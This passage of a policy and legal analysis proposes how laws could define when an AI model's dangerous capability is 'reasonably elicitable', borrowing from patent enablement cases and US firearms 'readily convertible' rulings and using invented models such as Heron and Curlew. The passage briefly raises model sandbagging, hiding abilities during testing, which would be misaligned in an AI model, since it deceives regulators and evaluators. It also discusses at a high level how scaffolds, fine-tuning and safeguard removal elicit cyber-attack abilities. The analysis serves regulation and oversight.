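SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' risk management. One criterion is whether a company has justified that its elicitation is comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. In the overall ratings that *TIME* reported in July 2025, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, all of which SaferAI rated as weak. These scores combine many criteria, so they are only limited evidence about elicitation, and they predate Anthropic's current policy.

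METR's work gives a better idea of what an outsider can establish. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly (METR, 2026). It couldn't find one, and would have needed more hard tasks to set a limit from testing alone. It still judged that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier models and partly because of extra information from Anthropic.

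METR's judgement may well have been right, but it relied on a trend, not a measurement of the new model. If a statute had required test results proving that Mythos 5 lacked the ability, METR could not have supplied them.

Outside reviewers also depend on the company for access and for permission to publish. For its October assessment of research at Anthropic, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's conclusions. A regulator with the power to see all the evidence would not need to rely on METR's account, but the public would still have to rely on the regulator's.

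### How much doubt should be enough

"Cannot rule out" is the most cautious test that companies have used in practice, and caution is justified when mistakes are lopsided. Suppose that treating a harmless model as dangerous costs D, clearing a dangerous one costs H, and precautions would prevent the harm. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, precautions are worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)D, or

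p > D / (D + H)

If H is 50 times D, a probability of about 2% is enough, but if H is only three times D, the probability must be 25%. Extra filters and monitoring keep D fairly low, so a company can reasonably adopt them on weak evidence. A recall or a ban makes D much larger, so the doubt that justified ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 would not automatically have justified banning the model.

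The rule also removes the incentive to test weakly that the demonstrated standard creates. But even good tests can become too easy to measure what a model can do, as METR found with Mythos 5. A strict version of the rule would then restrict a model because no one had written a hard enough test, regardless of what the model could do.

So far the companies have avoided that result by using their own judgement, and the test's dependence on that judgement is its main weakness as a legal model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, a statute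 that relied on the company's finding would also rely on staffing decisions that the company can change at will.

Anthropic has built in more outside review. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewer. But Anthropic still makes the determination and writes the threshold. In May 2026 it narrowed the definition of its threshold for new biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes changes to that threshold and to the one for automated research.

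Such revisions can be improvements. The April 2026 update, for instance, clarified that "doubling" referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, nevertheless expects that the company would modify a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. That may be sensible risk management, but a developer subject to a prohibition could not be allowed to change the threshold itself. The developer would have to persuade the regulator that the definition was wrong, or show that its model fell outside it.

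## Defining the reasonably resourced actor with help from patent law

Before a developer can argue that its model falls outside a prohibition, it has to know whose efforts the definition assumes. Goemans and colleagues would ask what an actor with given resources could elicit from the model in a given time. They look to threat modelling, the study of who might cause harm and how, to identify that actor. A statute also has to describe the actor's resources well enough for a court to apply the definition.

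### What the actor's resources can buy

Goemans and colleagues distinguish three sources of improvement that change the underlying model only slightly or not at all. Each requires a different kind of resource.

Inference gain comes from giving a model more computing time when it runs. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using more tokens. A monetary budget accounts for almost all of this gain, because anyone can rent computing power.

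Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and scaffolds, or from fine-tuning it for a narrow use. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such system to discover a previously unknown software flaw. This gain depends more on skill than on money, and once someone publishes the method, others can copy it cheaply. That is why Heron's elicitation cost fell from $2 million to $60,000 in June.

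Asset gain comes from restricted assets, such as undisclosed software flaws or data on enhanced pathogens. Because these assets are secret, the size of the gain is very hard to estimate.

The test should usually exclude a state's secret data. A developer can't test its model with data it isn't allowed to see, so it couldn't find out whether the model was legal. Only a few governments hold such data, and a ban on releasing a model is mostly meant to stop other people from misusing it. Some secret data, such as a classified list of the flaws in a target's software, would also supply the ability instead of eliciting it, much as the French-English dictionary would.

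The exception is a law meant to stop a hostile government from using the model. Leaving out that government's secrets would ignore part of the threat. Such a law could make the hostile government its reference actor and have officials who know similar secrets test the model, although Goemans and colleagues note that results from one set of restricted assets may not apply to another. If secret data leaks, an ordinary reference actor should be treated as having it from that day on.

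### The skilled person

Patent courts have dealt with a similar problem for more than a century. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. In the United States, the description must enable a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. This person is a legal fiction. *Person Having Ordinary Skill In The Art (“PHOSITA”)*, a guide by the law firm Klarquist, quotes court decisions that compare this person to the "reasonable person" of negligence law and distinguish ordinary skill from an expert's.

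The description can leave the skilled person some work to do. *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) manual for examiners, traces the test to a 1916 Supreme Court case, where the question was whether the necessary experimentation was undue or unreasonable. In a law on AI models, the description would correspond to the model and whatever the public knows about eliciting its abilities, the invention to the prohibited ability, and the skilled person to the reference actor.

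The skilled person can also improvise. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered whether it was obvious to put an electronic sensor on a known type of adjustable car pedal. It found that the lower court had applied too narrow a test of whether earlier designs would lead a designer to that combination. The Court said the skilled person is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who will try the known options when there are a limited number of predictable ones. Obviousness is a separate requirement from enablement, but the same idea suits a reference actor. A team that can read two papers can combine a scaffold from one with a fine-tuning method from the other, even if nobody has published the combination.

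The court also warned against hindsight, which is a serious danger in disputes about models because a case will often begin after somebody has got the model to do the prohibited task. By then, it will seem that any competent engineer would have written the hobbyist's scaffold in March.

### Counting attempts in *In re Wands*

The Federal Circuit (1988), the US appeals court for patents, gave the leading account of undue experimentation in *In re Wands*. The inventors claimed a test for hepatitis B that used a particular class of antibody. Their method produced 143 promising cell lines. They examined nine of these further, found four that met the claim, and froze the other 134. The patent office counted 4 successes in 143, or 2.8%, and considered the method unreliable, while the inventors counted 4 in 9, or 44%.

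The court sided with the inventors. It considered it unduly harsh to treat cell lines as failures when nobody had fully tested them. It also took an "experiment" in this field to mean the whole attempt to make an antibody, from immunising the mice to screening the cells. The inventors had done this three times and succeeded each time. Three successes in three attempts are weak statistical evidence, consistent with a true success rate as low as 37% at 95% confidence, but the court also relied on the guidance in the patent and the high level of skill in the field.

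A similar argument about how to count attempts will arise over models. Suppose a team samples 10,000 answers from a model, checks them automatically and finds one working attack. The success rate is 0.01% per answer, but the project succeeded. If checking takes little effort, the project is the better unit for judging what the team can achieve. A statute that requires success in half of all attempts therefore has to define "attempt".

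### The eight factors applied to a model

*Wands* is best known for its eight factors for deciding whether experimentation is undue. They resemble the considerations American courts use to decide how "readily" someone can convert an object into a firearm. The USPTO manual instructs examiners to weigh all the evidence and never to rely on one factor while ignoring the others.

Another invented model, Curlew, shows how the factors would apply under the Heron law. The reference actor is again five skilled engineers with $500,000 and three months. Nobody has seen Curlew take control of a hardened network. In 40 runs with the best public scaffold, it usually got inside but never took control, because it lost track of the logins it had stolen. Specialists agree that the likely remedy is a tool for storing logins plus fine-tuning on about 200 worked examples. Two engineers could build and test this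 in ten weeks for $200,000. Other teams have tried the same remedy on five comparable models, and it worked on three.

| *Wands* factor | Question about a model | Curlew |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the claims | How wide a range of tasks must the model be able to do? | One kind of break-in |
| Nature of the invention | Does the task need laboratory work, or only software? | Only software, so trials are quick |
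| State of the prior art | Which elicitation methods were public at the time? | The scaffold and the fine-tuning method |
| Level of ordinary skill | What can the reference actor's team do, and with what tools? | Five engineers can do the work of two |
| Predictability | How often have these methods worked on similar models? | Three times in five |
| Direction provided | Do papers, documentation or partial successes show what to try next? | Yes, because every run failed for the same reason |
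| Working examples | Has anyone got this model, or one like it, to do the task? | Not Curlew, but three comparable models |
| Quantity of experimentation | How much money, time and computing would the rest of the work take? | $200,000 and ten weeks |

Most of the factors suggest that Curlew's ability is reasonably elicitable, and the main doubt is about predictability. One project has perhaps a 60% chance of success. The team has enough people and money to run two at once, and if the two were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.4², or 84%. They wouldn't be fully independent, because the same problem might make both fail, so the true figure is probably between 60% and 84%. Five earlier projects are also a small sample, and teams may be more likely to publish their successes.

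Curlew is covered if the law requires only that the reference actor would more likely than not succeed, but not if it requires a 90% chance of success. "Could bring it out" doesn't settle which standard applies, so a drafter needs to specify the actor's required probability of success as well as the model's success rate per attempt.

Patent law treats time and money as two considerations among many. The manual cites *United States v. Telectronics*, in which studies costing about $50,000 and taking 6 to 12 months were not enough on their own to show undue experimentation. A prohibition needs firmer limits because developers have to know in advance what is illegal. The statute could fix the actor's budget and deadline, and let a court use the other factors as evidence of whether the actor would succeed within them. The court could not then decide that a higher budget, such as $600,000, was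 reasonable.

### Broad claims and trial and error

The Supreme Court returned to enablement in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). The USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) explain that Amgen had claimed every antibody that binds to certain parts of the protein PCSK9 and stops it from attaching to a cholesterol receptor. Amgen's patents identified 26 such antibodies by structure, but the claims covered potentially millions. To find the others, a scientist would have to generate candidates and screen each one. The court reasoned that "the more one claims, the more one must enable" and unanimously held the claims invalid.

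A regulator should face a similar burden. Evidence that Curlew could break into one kind of network wouldn't show that it had a general ability to conduct "offensive cyber operations". But a model can be dangerous without a general ability, for example if it can help make a single pathogen. A drafter can address both points by listing specific tasks and making any one of them sufficient to meet the threshold.

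The guidelines also discuss *Medytox v. Galderma*, in which the patent claimed a treatment that worked in at least 50% of patients. The claim failed because the Federal Circuit read this as a range up to 100% and upheld a finding that a skilled person couldn't get above 62% without undue experimentation. A developer might make the same argument about a law that covers models succeeding in "50% or more" of attempts, so the statute should make clear that reaching 50% is enough.

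Patent law's treatment of trial and error is less useful for AI models. In *Baxalta v. Genentech*, decided after *Amgen*, the Federal Circuit held that "random trial-and-error discovery, without more" is unreasonable experimentation. That makes sense for patents, because an inventor who leaves the public to search at random has taught it very little. But an attacker only needs a method that works, and a computer can try thousands of prompts overnight. If random changes to a prompt work once in 5,000 tries and each try costs $10, the expected cost is $50,000, well within the reference actor's budget. A law on models should count trial and error at its expected cost. If nobody can estimate the chance of success, however, the regulator hasn't shown that the actor could afford the search.

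### Evidence that arrives later

Examiners judge enablement as of the date when the inventor filed the application. The USPTO manual observes that a description which would not have been enabling in January 1990 might be enabling if someone filed the same text in January 1996, because skilled people would know more by then. A law on models needs an equivalent, the assessment date, whose methods and knowledge decide whether a model met the standard. (Treaty law has its own rules about time.)

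Some later evidence can still count after a date is fixed. An applicant can submit experiments done after filing to show that the invention works, but the examiner has to check that the experiments used only the original description and what was well known at the time of filing. In *Wands*, the inventors reported another success after filing, and the court gave it some weight even though they hadn't said how many cell lines they had screened.

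By this rule, the university team's success with Heron in September is poor evidence about March, because the team used a scaffold that didn't exist until June. Repeating the test with only the methods available in March would give better evidence. *Generative AI and the Problem Solution Approach*, published in epi Information, a journal for European patent attorneys, suggests that a patent tribunal could use an archived model from before the relevant date if it is worried that a chatbot's answers reflect later knowledge. Regulators could similarly archive scaffolds, tools and AI assistants. Even with these archives, engineers who know that the June scaffold works will find it hard to search as if they didn't.

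Later failures can be more informative than later successes. In *In re Wright*, the Federal Circuit accepted an article published five years after the filing date as evidence that the field was too unpredictable at the time of filing. If skilled teams with better methods still can't get Heron to do the task two years from now, the reference actor almost certainly couldn't have done it in March.

### Properties nobody had noticed

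A regulator might object that Heron's ability was in its weights all along, regardless of what anyone knew in March. A patent doctrine seems to support this. A patent is invalid if an earlier publication already disclosed the invention, and a publication can inherently disclose a feature it never mentions if anyone who follows the publication will produce that feature.

The leading example is the Federal Circuit's *Schering Corporation v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003). Schering held a patent on loratadine, the allergy drug sold as Claritin, and a later one on DCL, a compound that the body makes from loratadine. The earlier patent didn't mention DCL, but the court held the claims to DCL invalid because anyone who takes loratadine produces it. The court didn't require that a skilled person at the time would have recognised this.

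The doctrine is much narrower than the merely possible standard. DCL formed "necessarily and inevitably" under normal conditions, in amounts that tests could readily detect. The court distinguished an older case, *In re Seaborg*, in which an earlier process might have produced a billionth of a gram of a radioactive isotope in forty tons of material. That undetectable trace didn't count.

For a model, the nearest parallel is an ability that appears under ordinary prompting but that nobody has thought to test. If a chemist asks a model an ordinary question a year after release and gets a working recipe for a nerve agent, the model could already do this on the day of its release, and the developer shouldn't be able to argue that nobody had noticed. Heron is different because its ability didn't appear under normal conditions in March. Somebody first had to invent a better scaffold or spend $2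 million. A court should therefore apply a later finding to the assessment date if the tester used only methods that were ordinary on that date. If the tester used a new method, the court has to return to the question of undue experimentation.

### Putting numbers on the actor

None of the patent cases gives the skilled person a budget. The security provisions of the EU's Code of Practice, however, describe an attacker with roughly the resources of ten professionals working for several months with €1 million.

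This attacker is a thief trying to steal model weights, so the description would have to change before it could define who elicits a capability. People who are good at breaking into companies may know little about fine-tuning, and less about biology. The figure also doesn't show how much of the money is for computing. If the ten professionals work for six months at €100,000 a year each, wages take half the budget. At the $168 median cost of a successful attack on Zero Energy, and ignoring the exchange rate, the other €500,000 would buy about 3,000 attempts. Unpaid attackers could afford about twice as many.

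The Code's recitals, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, call for providers to consider the computing and other software that people might foreseeably use with a model, but they don't quantify either. A statute that borrowed the security attacker as its standard would have to add those numbers. It should also specify the team's skills, whether the budget includes wages, and whether the team can fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards.

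The right numbers depend on the harm. A lone amateur may be a realistic actor for fraud, while a law about new biological weapons might assume a well-funded laboratory. Using the same actor for every prohibition would be simpler, but that actor would need enough resources for the worst harm, and the law would then ban models over minor abilities that only an expensive team could elicit.

### Where the analogy fails

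An inventor seeking a patent has good reason to explain the invention clearly, and benefits if a court finds that the remaining work is easy. The developer of a suspect model benefits if the work looks hard, so it has reason to reveal as little as possible about how to elicit the ability. The model may also be sandbagging, a problem with no counterpart in a patent description. A court that borrows the *Wands* factors shouldn't let a developer benefit from its own silence. If the developer's engineers know a cheap way to elicit the ability, their knowledge is good evidence of what other skilled people could work out.

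Patent law also doesn't model attackers. Its skilled person has ordinary ability, which is a sensible measure of what a patent teaches. But if a thousand people try to misuse a model, the most capable one may matter much more than the average one. An attacker can use stolen computing power and ignore professional norms. For AI thresholds, "ordinary skill" should therefore mean the skill of a realistic attacker for the harm in question, which could be well above the average for engineers.

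The last difficulty is that AI tools keep raising what ordinary people can do. Patent lawyers are already arguing about this. Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, warns that generative AI threatens the patent system by making all inventions obvious, and asks what happens if the skilled person has access to it. The USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked the public how AI affects ordinary skill. Baker Botts' *Patent Obviousness in the AI Era* reports that stakeholders disagree about whether the standard should rise.

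So far the US patent office has kept the traditional skilled person. Messinger reports in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* that officials confirmed the office's own AI tools assess obviousness without assuming that the skilled person uses a wide-ranging AI tool. The officials also said they were monitoring the case law. American courts don't appear to have settled the question.

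GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO* describes two European cases on a narrower point, in which a party offered ChatGPT's answers to show how a skilled person would read a patent. The European Patent Office's appeal boards refused to treat a chatbot as equivalent to the skilled person. They noted that its answers may draw on documents published after the relevant date, that users don't know what it learned from, and that its answers depend on the question's wording. IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* records that the board revoked the patent in one of the cases, decided in April 2025. Neither ruling prevents a tribunal from finding that skilled people now use AI in their work.

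Legislators writing a law on dangerous models can't wait until this is settled in patent law. A reference actor without AI tools would be weaker than real attackers, who can use whatever is on the market, including the suspect model itself. The reference actor should have every tool that was available to similar actors on the assessment date. The drawback for developers is that a better coding assistant from one company could bring another company's unchanged model within the prohibition.

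The assistant might also do the prohibited task itself. If Curlew's engineers used a much stronger model to plan the whole break-in and used Curlew only to type the commands, their success would show little about Curlew's ability. A simple check is to give the same team the same tools and budget but replace Curlew with a harmless model of similar size. If the team still succeeds, the ability did not come from Curlew.

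## Measuring how close a latent capability is, with help from firearms law

American firearms law covers some objects that can't yet fire a shot, which makes it a useful comparison for abilities that a model doesn't yet show. Patent courts ask whether the remaining work is undue, while courts in firearms cases ask whether it is quick and easy. Judges have had to decide this using evidence of how long the work takes, what tools it requires and how much it costs.

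### Why the law covers guns that don't shoot

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun dealers to hold licences, keep sales records and check buyers' backgrounds, and requires manufacturers to mark each gun with a serial number. If the Act covered only working guns, a seller could avoid these requirements by leaving the last few holes for the buyer to drill. Some companies have come close to this by selling kits that people finish at home. According to the Supreme Court's leading decision on these kits, *Bondi, Attorney General, et al. v. VanDerStok et al* (2025), police sent the federal government about 1,600 untraceable "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

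Two phrases extend the law to unfinished weapons. Under the 1968 Act, a firearm includes any weapon that "may readily be converted" to use an explosive charge to fire a projectile. Under the National Firearms Act, which requires owners to register machineguns, a machinegun includes a weapon that "can be readily restored" to fire several shots with one pull of the trigger.

Both definitions also cover working weapons, which are like a model that does the prohibited task when a user asks. The word "readily" extends the definitions to weapons that need a little work, but not to everything a machinist could turn into a gun. "Readily" is therefore much closer to the reasonably elicitable standard than to the merely possible one.

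### From a day in a machine shop to 21 minutes at home

The Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Larry Smith* (1973) concerned a Thompson submachine gun with its barrel welded shut. A government firearms officer testified that the most feasible repair was to cut off the barrel, then drill and rethread the receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism) to fit a new barrel. The work would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. The trial judge called the issue "a matter of judgment" and found that a working day was quick enough, given the purpose of the law. The appeals court upheld Smith's conviction for possessing an unregistered machinegun.

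In 2006 two appeals courts considered nearly identical rifles. A company called MK Specialties had welded together the halves of decommissioned M14 military rifles and altered them to fire one shot at a time. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) said one could be made to fire automatically in 45 minutes with a hand grinder, a drill press and files.

In the first case, the owner's expert estimated that the work would take four to six hours with the right machinery, or two to three with handmade parts that might malfunction. Judge Moore (2006), in *United States of America v. One Trw, Model M14, 7.62 Caliber Rifle*, assumed the full six hours and still held that the rifle was a machinegun. Judge Griffin dissented because he thought it defied common sense to call four to six hours of an expert gunsmith's work quick and easy. He also cited legislative history suggesting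 that Congress had meant "only a simple mechanical operation".

In the second case, the owner's expert, who also owned MK Specialties, said that ATF had left out a weld and that the job would take about two hours. Judge McKeown (2006) found that two hours was within the ordinary meaning of "readily". The expert later added that restoring the rifle to its original military specifications would take about five hours, but McKeown considered this irrelevant because the statute requires only that the rifle fire automatically. For the same reason, a crude modification that gets a model past the law's minimum success rate should count, even if a specialist could have done a much better job.

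The government lost an earlier case, *United States v. Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* (1980), which Moore distinguished. Restoring those museum guns would have taken an expert gunsmith from four to more than thirty hours. The work would also have required tools costing up to $65,000 and essential parts that nobody could find in the United States, and the restored guns might have injured whoever fired them. Four hours is half the time in Smith's case, so time alone doesn't explain the different results.

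The parts kit that the Supreme Court considered in 2025, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, was much closer to a working gun. It contained everything needed for a semiautomatic pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built the gun in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from public YouTube videos.

The Court decided whether 21 minutes was quick enough by comparing the kit with an example in the statute. The 1968 Act counts starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events, as weapons. A person with no specialised knowledge can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour with everyday tools. The kit took no more time or skill, so it counted too. Although the vote was 7–2, the Court needed only one example of a kit that qualified, because the challengers had argued that the Act could never cover a kit. The Court left open how much more work would put a kit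 outside the Act.

A statute on AI could name its own yardstick, such as an archived model with a documented procedure for bringing out the prohibited ability. Any model that took no more effort than the yardstick would be over the threshold. The drafter should fix that amount of effort when the law passes. Otherwise, if better methods cut the yardstick's time from 40 hours to 4, a model that still took 20 hours would no longer be over the threshold, even though it had become no safer.

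The 1968 definition also requires the object to be a "weapon" before anyone considers how easily it converts. The Supreme Court compared deciding whether an unfinished object qualifies to the puzzle of how many grains a heap of sand can lose before it stops being a heap. Nobody would call a few scribbled lines a novel, or a pile of logs a table, and ATF's rules exempt an unformed block of metal. Gannet, the weather model, is like that block because it had the prohibited capability under the merely possible standard only in the sense that someone could retrain it completely. A requirement that the model contribute substantially to the ability would exclude it, whatever the retraining cost.

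A drafter should avoid the word "restored". Both M14 owners argued that nobody could restore their rifles to automatic fire because the rifles, as MK Specialties had built them, had never fired automatically. They lost, partly because the halves used to build the rifles had come from machineguns. The same argument about a model would be harder to settle. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals arguably restores an ability it had before safety training, but fine-tuning that combines scattered knowledge into a new skill doesn't restore anything. The phrase "modified or used" would cover both kinds of fine-tuning.

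### The eight factors and what happened to the rule

ATF's *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2022) added a test for "readily" to federal regulations. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) lists the test's eight factors as time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, availability of parts, scope and feasibility. These factors match a list that Moore compiled from earlier decisions. Scope is how much of the object has to change, and feasibility is whether the work would damage it or make it malfunction. The other six are parts of what this reference calls elicitation cost. ATF can consider other factors, and the rule doesn't set a score at which an object is covered.

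A federal judge in Texas vacated the rule in 2023, the Fifth Circuit largely agreed, and the Supreme Court reversed in March 2025. That decision settled only whether the 1968 Act gave ATF the authority to regulate such items. The challengers then turned to constitutional arguments. According to the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF’s Frame and Receiver Rule* (2026), the foundation and the company Defense Distributed asked the Texas court in April 2026 to rule for them without a trial.

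In August Judge Reed O'Connor did so, holding that the rule's definitions were too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process and that they violated the Second Amendment. According to The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, the injunction protects only Defense Distributed, the foundation and its members, and only for four of the company's products, so the rule remains in place for everyone else.

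The due process ruling is relevant to AI models because an AI statute that borrowed the eight factors would be open to the same challenge. The Second Amendment ruling has no obvious bearing on them.

### A published scaffold and five months of fine-tuning

Two more invented models, Dunlin and Bittern, show how the factors would work. Nobody has seen either break into a hardened network, the task in the Heron law. Dunlin could do it with a scaffold that anyone can download, while Bittern would first need long and specialised fine-tuning.

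| Factor | Dunlin | Bittern |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One afternoon | Five months |
| Ease | Follow published instructions | Many rounds of training and testing, with no guide |
| Expertise | One ordinary programmer | Four specialists |
| Equipment | A laptop and access to the model | Weeks of rented high-end computing |
| Availability of parts | The scaffold is free online | The team must write its own training examples |
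| Expense | $200 | $900,000 |
| Scope | No change to the weights | Changes to many of the weights |
| Feasibility | No risk to the model | Other abilities may suffer |

Dunlin resembles the Polymer80 kit, and any court would probably find that it meets the test. Bittern is closer to the museum guns. It is also beyond the means of the reference actor in the Heron law, a team of five engineers with $500,000 and three months, so the two approaches give the same result for both models.

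They differ on cases in between. Suppose somebody publishes a good set of training examples, so Bittern now takes ten weeks and $400,000. The Heron law would cover it, but few judges would call ten weeks of specialist work quick and easy. The longest job that counted as "ready" in the cases above took eight hours. A legislature worried about well-funded groups could borrow the factors from firearms law but should omit the word "readily", which could exclude most of what such groups can do.

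The word could also cover too much, because Moore treated it as relative. In her example, a restoration that took ten hours and $500 would count as ready for a car but not for a skateboard, because a car is more complex. A leading model is among the most complex manufactured objects. If Bittern had cost $100 million to train, its original $900,000 conversion would come to less than 1% of that, and a regulator could argue that this was a minor adjustment. The argument would get easier as training costs rose, even though the same number of people could afford the conversion. The law should compare the cost of conversion with the attacker's means, not with the cost of the model.

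Scope and feasibility also need adjusting for AI. In Smith's case, drilling out the weld was a second method, but it might have bent or broken the barrel. A team that has a model's weights can copy them before it starts, so a failed attempt wastes time and computing but leaves the original intact. Scope is a poor measure of effort, since changing millions of weights can be easy and finding the right prompt can take months. It may be more useful as evidence of whether a team brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

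### Is "readily" too vague?

TechSpot reports that O'Connor objected that the rule doesn't establish when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm, which leaves people guessing and gives ATF too much discretion. The Justice Department had already answered this objection in the explanation that ATF (2022) published with the rule. The department cited many cases rejecting the claim that "readily" is vague, and said it had added the exclusion for unmachined articles to remove any doubt. Defense Distributed (2025) argued in a court filing that the Texas court shouldn't follow these old decisions from other circuits, and quoted an appeals judge who had called them a "mishmash" drawn from two different statutes.

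The strongest evidence for the challengers is probably the first M14 case, in which three experienced judges disagreed about the same rifle and the same six hours. Two thought no reasonable juror could doubt it was a machinegun, and the third thought the opposite conclusion was common sense. McKeown, however, refused to treat the phrase as ambiguous merely because someone could propose a narrower reading. That seems right for a two-hour job. But gun makers can consult half a century of decisions, and courts compare new cases with old ones. vLex's *United States v. Smith*, a listing of later cases, includes one in which the court compared a 90-minute restoration with the earlier six and eight hours. The first developer to face a ban on AI capabilities would have no earlier decisions to consult.

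Two members of the majority in the 2025 case suggested ways to deal with uncertainty about what the law covers. Justice Kavanaugh accepted that someone acting in good faith might struggle to tell which kits the Act covers, but he was reassured that most of the relevant penalties apply only to people who break the law "willfully", meaning they know their conduct is illegal. *Staples v. United States* addressed a different question, whether an owner must know about the features that make a weapon illegal. An AI statute could reserve fines and prison for developers who knew they were breaking the law, and still let the regulator restrict a model whose developer had made an honest mistake.

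Justice Sotomayor pointed out that a manufacturer in doubt can send its product to ATF for a classification. A developer could similarly ask a regulator to classify a model before releasing it, which would remove much of the unfairness. The ruling would have to state which elicitation methods it considered, because better methods would make it out of date.

Justice Thomas, dissenting, worried more broadly that the majority's reasoning "offers no limiting principle". His example was the AR-15, the most popular semiautomatic rifle in America. One appeals judge had written that people can turn any AR-15 into a machinegun with cheap pieces of metal, including coat hangers. If an object counts as whatever someone could convert it into, Thomas argued, millions of ordinary owners might be breaking the law. The majority replied that a separate, differently worded statute covers machineguns, and that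 the government itself didn't claim that AR-15 receivers were machinegun receivers.

A similar problem could easily arise with AI. If someone published an easy-to-use scaffold that brought out a prohibited ability in the world's most popular model, a test based on ease of conversion would immediately make the model illegal. That might be the right result if the ability were dangerous enough, but the legislature should decide in advance what happens to the people and businesses that rely on the model.

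### Fixing a number of hours

A fixed limit would be much clearer, but sellers would then know exactly how much work to leave undone. If the limit for gun kits were 60 minutes of work, someone would design a kit that took 61. A developer could likewise leave a short fine-tuning run to its customers.

A number of hours also means little unless the worker's skills and tools are specified. The eight-hour figure in Smith's case was for work in a machine shop, and the job would have taken far longer in a garage. The courts never agreed on what skills and tools to assume. One trial court described a "reasonably skilled and informed" worker with common tools and excluded the resources of a master machinist. An earlier Ninth Circuit decision considered the defendant's own experience converting weapons. *Kelly v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief filed in the Supreme Court, addresses whether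 a judge could rely on what someone with technical expertise could do.

If the owner's skill counted, the same rifle could legally be a machinegun when a gunsmith owned it and an ordinary rifle when his neighbor did. That test would be unworkable for a model with millions of users. Using a reference actor with a set budget, deadline and skills avoids this problem. It also makes the limit harder to design around, because a developer would have to leave months of expensive work undone, and few customers would want to finish it.

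### Who times the conversion

The only evidence about restoring Smith's gun came from a government firearms officer. ATF's experts also had an interest in the M14 cases, and their figure of 45 minutes was much lower than the owners' experts' estimates of two and six hours. The courts accepted the owners' figures and did not need to resolve the disagreement, because the rifles met the test either way. Bittern at $400,000 would be a much closer case. If a regulator put the cost at $400,000 and the developer at $1 million, the choice of expert would decide whether the model was legal.

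The burden of proof also favoured the government. It had to show only probable cause to seize the rifles, and each owner then had to prove that the seizure was improper. This burden is similar to the "cannot rule out" rule in AI companies' safety policies, and it makes the quality of the government's testing more important.

The agency can also change its interpretation. Thomas quoted a 2021 brief in which ATF argued that the "readily" language did not apply to unfinished frames and receivers, the core parts of a gun. ATF took the opposite position in its 2022 rule. Developers would have reason to fear similar reversals from an AI regulator.

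Courts should still be sceptical of makers' claims. MK Specialties told one buyer that nobody could convert its rifle to automatic fire without damaging the receiver or making it useless, but the company's own expert later described how to do it in two hours. Courts should be similarly sceptical when a developer says it has permanently removed an ability from a model.

The kit test is a better precedent than the M14 estimates because the person who built the gun was new to the kit and had less benefit of hindsight. But ATF's 21 minutes came from only one person, so we can't tell how much the time varies between people. For a disputed model, the regulator could give the reference actor's budget to several teams that hadn't worked on the model before and log everything they did. The developer could choose one of the teams.

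### Where models differ from guns

The time needed to convert a particular gun is fairly stable. Rethreading a receiver takes about as long one year as the next, so a court can still use the eight hours from 1973 as a guide. The Supreme Court noted that 3D printing and reinforced polymers had made home gunmaking practical for people who couldn't have afforded the equipment in 1968, but that change took decades. Heron's elicitation cost fell by 97% in three months. Elicitation for Bittern would take five months and $900,000. If both figures halved every six months, they would fall within the reference actor's limits in about five months. A finding that a model is far from a dangerous ability therefore probably needs an expiry date as well as an assessment date.

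It also matters whose tools and instructions count. For unfinished frames and receivers, the 2022 rule lets ATF consider the tools, templates and instructions that the seller provides. Thomas objected that a piece of metal sold with a drilling guide could be a firearm while an identical piece sold without one was not, and the majority did not decide the issue. With models, the most important tools will often come from people other than the developer. Counting only what the developer supplies would be fairer to the developer, but it would leave Dunlin outside the law even though anyone could use it to break into a network in an afternoon. That is another reason to count everything available to the reference actor.

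The other difference is that each gun has to be converted separately, whereas a team that has converted a model whose weights it holds can copy the result for almost nothing. Ten working guns like Smith's would take about 80 hours in the machine shop, and every buyer of a Polymer80 kit has to do the work again. Almost no one could pay Bittern's $900,000 alone, but a thousand people could split it for $900 each, or one wealthy group could pay it all and give the copies away.

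So for weapons it makes sense to ask what an ordinary person could do in an afternoon, since that determines how many people will have working guns. For a model that people can copy, a better question is whether anyone likely to share a converted version has the resources to make one.

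## Models whose weights anyone can download

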